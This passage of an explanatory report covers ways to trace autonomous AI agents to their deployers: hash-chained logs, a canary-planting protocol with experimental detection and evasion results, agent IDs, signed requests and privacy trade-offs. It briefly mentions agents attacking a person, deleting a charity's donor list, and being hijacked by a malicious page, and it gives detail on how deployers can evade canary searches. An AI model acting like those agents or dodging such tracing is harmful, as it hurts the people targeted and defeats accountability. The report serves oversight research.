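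The maintainers have less control over some faults. If a deployer writes an aggressive persona file, the maintainers can offer a better default but can't change the deployer's copy. If the fault is in the model, they can add safeguards around the model while they wait for someone else to correct the fault.

Maintainers could also make transcripts harder to alter without detection. One standard technique is a hash chain, in which the software calculates a short code *h* for each log entry *e* from that entry and the previous code:

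*h*ₜ = H(*h*ₜ₋₁, *e*ₜ).

Changing an old entry changes its code and every later code. A deployer who controls the computer could recalculate all the codes, so the software would also need to send the latest code to an outside service at regular intervals. That service would receive only the codes, not the private messages.

A deployer could still turn the feature off or delete the log. The chain would mainly help deployers who want to be believed. If MJ Rathbun's deployer had kept such a log, including the persona file and its edits, they could have shown Shambaugh which version of the file the agent was using on the night of the attack.

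## Can an agent be traced to its deployer afterwards?

A tamper-evident log doesn't help if the deployer stays hidden. Someone else then has to link the conduct the victim saw to an account that only the model vendor can look up. Chocron and colleagues have designed a protocol for this, which works best while the agent is still active.

### A signal the vendor can search for

The protocol relies on a canary, a distinctive signal that an authorised party puts where the agent will read it. The agent passes what it reads to its model, so the canary ends up in the vendor's logs next to a customer's account. There are four steps:

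1. Planting. The authorised party, perhaps a police force, picks canaries at random from a larger set, keeps its choice secret and puts them in material for the agent. If the agent answers messages, the party can simply write to it. Otherwise the party has to predict which page or file the agent will open next.
2. Timing. The party notes when the agent read the material, using the time of the message or an alert that goes off when the agent opens the file.
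3. Searching. The party asks each participating vendor to look for the canaries in sessions that were active in a narrow window around that time.
4. Reviewing. Each vendor ranks the sessions that match. It can warn or suspend the customer itself, or pass the result on for an investigation or legal proceedings.

An exact-text canary is a string, such as an invented case number or filename, that the vendor can find with an ordinary text search. It suits cases where the deployer isn't hiding anything, such as a badly configured price-monitoring agent. A meaning-based canary is a property of the material, such as a caller's angry tone or the purpose of a web page. It can survive ordinary processing that changes the wording, such as automatic transcription of a phone call, but the vendor needs a trained classifier to recognise it. Many callers are angry, so the party plants several properties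 and the vendor looks for the combination.

### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on three kinds of simulated activity. For conversations, they generated 200,000 twelve-turn chats with the language model Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. For web browsing, they planted canaries in pages from a 10,000-page sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For hacking, they had an agent based on Qwen 3.5-9B attack 15 practice websites.

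Exact-text searches found every code planted in the conversations and practice websites, as long as the code reached the model. Software removed some codes when it stripped down a page before passing it to the model, so where the codes are planted matters.

Results for meaning-based canaries depended on how many the party planted and how many the vendor had to find before declaring a match. The table's last column shows how many false matches the measured rate would produce in 20,000 innocent sessions, a number chosen for illustration.

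| Setting | Planted | Needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched | False matches in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 300 |
| Conversations | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 40 |
| Web pages | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 2,120 |
| Web pages | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 46 |
| Hacking | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 720 |
| Hacking | 7 | 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 360 |

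The detection rates are high, but even at the strictest settings, a vendor would have to rule out dozens of innocent customers. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the output as a list of candidates for review rather than an identification.

The hacking figures are the least certain because the false-match rate comes from only 150 sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. None of the tests used a vendor's real logs.

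Searching for exact text takes little computing. In a benchmark with up to 13,000 sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching the text as tokens, the form in which vendors already store it, was about twice as fast as searching it character by character. The vendor only has to search sessions from the relevant time window, not its whole archive. Meaning-based canaries need more computing because a classifier has to check each session.

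A deployer who expects this kind of search is harder to find. Chocron and colleagues simulated a deployer who knew the full list of possible canaries and tried to evade detection. With five canaries, the vendor still found 93.9% of marked web pages and 71.4% of hacking sessions, but only 19.2% of conversations. Evasion can also make the agent less effective. In separate hacking runs with six canaries, evasion reduced the share of challenges the agent solved from 39% to 17%.

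### How the window and the number of canaries affect chance matches

If each property appears in an innocent session with probability *q*, independently of the others, and the vendor requires at least *m* of *k* planted properties, the probability of a chance match is

*f* = Σ C(*k*, *j*) *q*ʲ (1 − *q*)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *m* to *k*.

With *N* innocent sessions in the window, the vendor should expect *N* × *f* false matches.

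If *q* is 10% and a match requires four of five planted properties, *f* is about 0.046%. A window containing 20,000 sessions would then produce about nine false matches, and one containing 2,000 would produce about one. Planting ten properties and requiring eight has a much larger effect than narrowing the window, reducing the expected number of false matches among the 20,000 sessions to less than 0.01.

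However, real properties tend to occur together. For instance, a page that looks like a shop's catalogue is also likely to have many navigation menus. This helps explain why measured rates can be much higher than a calculation like this suggests.

Planting a second, different set of canaries could reduce false matches. With nine planted and six needed for a match, about 40 of 20,000 innocent conversations would match the first time. If the second test were independent, the expected number matching both times would be only 0.08. However, the probability of finding the right account would fall from 79% with one test to about 62% if it had to match both times. An innocent customer whose conversations resembled the agent's might also still match twice.

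### When the agent has stopped

The protocol works only if the agent uses a vendor's model and is still reading new material, and if the vendor keeps searchable records and agrees to search them. It therefore cannot trace agents that run on self-hosted models. If the customer has a zero-retention arrangement, there may also be no records to search, unless the vendor briefly keeps the necessary data for this purpose.

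MJ Rathbun would have been a reasonable candidate for tracing during its 59 hours of regular activity, because it was responding to comments on GitHub. An authorised party could have put a reference code in a comment and asked the main vendors to search for it. Once the account went quiet, a new comment would have achieved nothing. The agent that deleted the charity's donor list may never have returned to the website. A finished incident like this may stay unsolved if no records from the time identify the deployer.

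Even if nobody planted a canary, text the agent read during the incident might serve as one. Chocron and colleagues count any sufficiently long passage that is unique within the search window as an exact-text canary. For example, the charity's server could have shown the agent an error message with a unique reference number, and the server log would give the time. A vendor could then search its logs from that night for the number, if it still had them. Chocron and colleagues tested planted signals in their experiments, so it isn't known how often this would work.

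A successful match also identifies an account rather than a person. The customer may have given a false name, or may be a victim too if a malicious web page hijacked the agent. Even when the name is right, investigators need logs from the time of the harm, not just the time of the canary, to explain what the agent did.

### Identifying agents in advance

Investigators could skip the search for an agent's deployer if the agent carried an identifier from the start. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system (roughly one chat session). The ID would combine a unique identifier with information such as the company running the system, the system's safety documents and any earlier incidents.

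Chan and colleagues give the example of a person who has an agent make scam phone calls through several sub-agents, possibly run by different companies. The telephone provider stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the companies, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police might also be able to trace the user through network addresses, so in this case the IDs might only save time.

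The scammer could avoid IDs by choosing a company that doesn't issue them or by running the agents privately. The telephone provider could then refuse to connect calls from agents without IDs. Chan and colleagues prefer to reserve such requirements for high-stakes activities, such as large payments and contacting people. They recommend that services otherwise admit agents without IDs, perhaps with limits on how many requests they can send.

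IDs can also point to the wrong person, because an attacker could attach someone else's ID to an agent. The person accused might not have the expertise to show what went wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against using an ID as the only evidence in an investigation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could also use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

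An ID helps investigators find the right company, but they still need an activity log to learn what happened. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes that both the companies running agents and the services those agents use should keep logs, with more detail for riskier activities. If a deployer keeps no log, the service's log still shows what the agent did there, but not why. To encourage people who run their own agents to use identifiers and keep logs, the paper suggests that courts could consider whether they did so when deciding liability. This might persuade careful hobbyists, but not people who expect never to be found.

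### Registration and identity standards

Some platforms already vouch for their users' agents. tianpan.co's *Your Agent Is Someone Else's Bot Problem* (2026) describes a "signed agents" programme that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare launched in August 2025. The platform running an agent cryptographically signs the agent's requests, and websites can check the signature. The signature works from any network address, which is useful because many agents share servers or run on people's own devices. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out a draft internet standard for this kind of signing.

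With a signature of this kind, the charity would know which platform to contact. The platform would then have to work out which customer was responsible and decide whether to disclose the name. If the deployer used an unregistered agent, the request would arrive unsigned, like most ordinary web traffic.

NIST is working on the related problem of identifying and authorising agents inside organisations. In February, it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST proposes to demonstrate existing commercial technology in business settings and produce a practical guide. This could help an employer establish which agent used a password and who had given it permission, but it would do little to help trace an outsider's agent.

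*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the available technology, finds that standards bodies mostly treat agents as software processes rather than users. It describes one approach that gives an agent credentials tied to its human or organisational owner, so that each delegation leaves a record leading back to a person. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) goes further with a prototype that combines a biometric check of the operator with cryptographic proof of which code the agent ran. An investigator would then have a verified operator and evidence that nobody had swapped the code. Most deployers would have no reason to provide such proof until services required it.

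| Measure | Who has to adopt it | What an investigator gains | What remains if the deployer opts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary tracing | Vendors and an authorised party | The account behind an active agent | Nothing from vendors if the model is self-hosted |
| Agent IDs | Companies running agents, and services that check IDs | A link to the company and session | An unidentified agent, which services can restrict |
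| Activity logs | Companies running agents, and the services they use | The agent's inputs and actions | The services' own logs |
| Platform signatures | Agent platforms and websites | The name of the platform | Unsigned traffic and a network address |
| Workplace identity standards | Employers and their software suppliers | The agent's permissions and owner | The employer's ordinary system logs |
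| Biometric binding | Deployers, and services that demand proof | A verified operator and the code that ran | Whatever the service recorded |

### How many agents identify themselves?

Few of the leading agents did so at the end of 2025. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed public information available up to 31 December 2025 about 30 widely used agents, and invited their developers to correct the results.

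| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default of disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| Stable name string and network addresses published for verification | 7 |
| Traffic made to look like a person using the Chrome browser | 6 |
| Cryptographically signed requests | 1 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed its requests. A signature lets a website confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but OpenAI would still have to identify the user. Staufer and colleagues relied on documentation and did not test the agents' behaviour, so some agents may identify themselves in ways their developers haven't described. The Index also leaves out most smaller agents, so its figures may not apply to them.

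Adoption of signatures appears to have grown during 2026. According to a summary by CHEQ, a security vendor, Shopify announced support for them in May and Google began signing traffic from its bots and crawlers in June. The summary is not an independent count. Google's signatures on its crawlers also do little to help trace a private individual's agent, because Google runs those crawlers itself.

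The standards are unfinished. Meunier and Major's document, dated 1 September 2026, is still a draft. NIST's document is a concept paper, so it doesn't require anyone to identify an agent, though the response suggests plenty of interest. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference talk scheduled for 10 November on the next steps.

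### Does traceability cost too much privacy?

As people use agents for more tasks, records of what an agent did reveal more about its user. Chan and colleagues warn that websites could track an agent's ID across services, much as they now track people with cookies. Companies might rank users by their agents' histories and unfairly refuse service to some of them. A government could force a company to reveal who was behind an agent, or a thief could steal the database that links IDs to customers.

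Requirements to use identified agents could also give a few companies a lot of power. *Visibility into AI Agents* cautions that if banks and shops accepted only agents from certified providers, people might have to put up with excessive logging or an agent that works poorly in their language. The paper points to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates, as a model for letting people obtain identifiers for agents they run themselves.

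Staufer and colleagues report that the AI search company Perplexity defended ignoring websites' instructions for bots by arguing that its assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch web pages for a user. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has a point, since a shop doesn't normally ask a customer's assistant for identification. But if a human assistant causes harm, investigators can ask them who gave the instructions, and an agent's answer to that question would be much less reliable.

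One reply to the privacy objections is that a website could learn that someone is accountable for an agent without learning that person's name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes an identity system for agents that includes this kind of selective disclosure. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests several levels of access, from overall statistics to records without names to fully identifiable records. Investigators could get identifiable records on request if they showed a compelling need, if an independent adjudicator approved, or both.

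Canary tracing requires less in advance, because deployers don't have to register or identify themselves to every website. The vendor runs the search internally and doesn't show the authorised party unrelated conversations. But the search still scans the sessions of many innocent customers, and the vendor might suspend one of them by mistake. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept requests only from authorised parties, keep an auditable record of each request, and review each match before acting on it.

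These safeguards depend heavily on who counts as authorised. Police could use the search to find a blackmailer, but a government could also use it to find the person behind a lawful agent that criticises it. Requiring a court to approve each search would offer some protection, but the agent might stop sending messages or the logs might expire before the court decided. To avoid this, a law could let the police plant the canary and ask the vendor to preserve the few relevant minutes of logs before the court rules, but forbid the vendor to search them or name a customer until the court approves.
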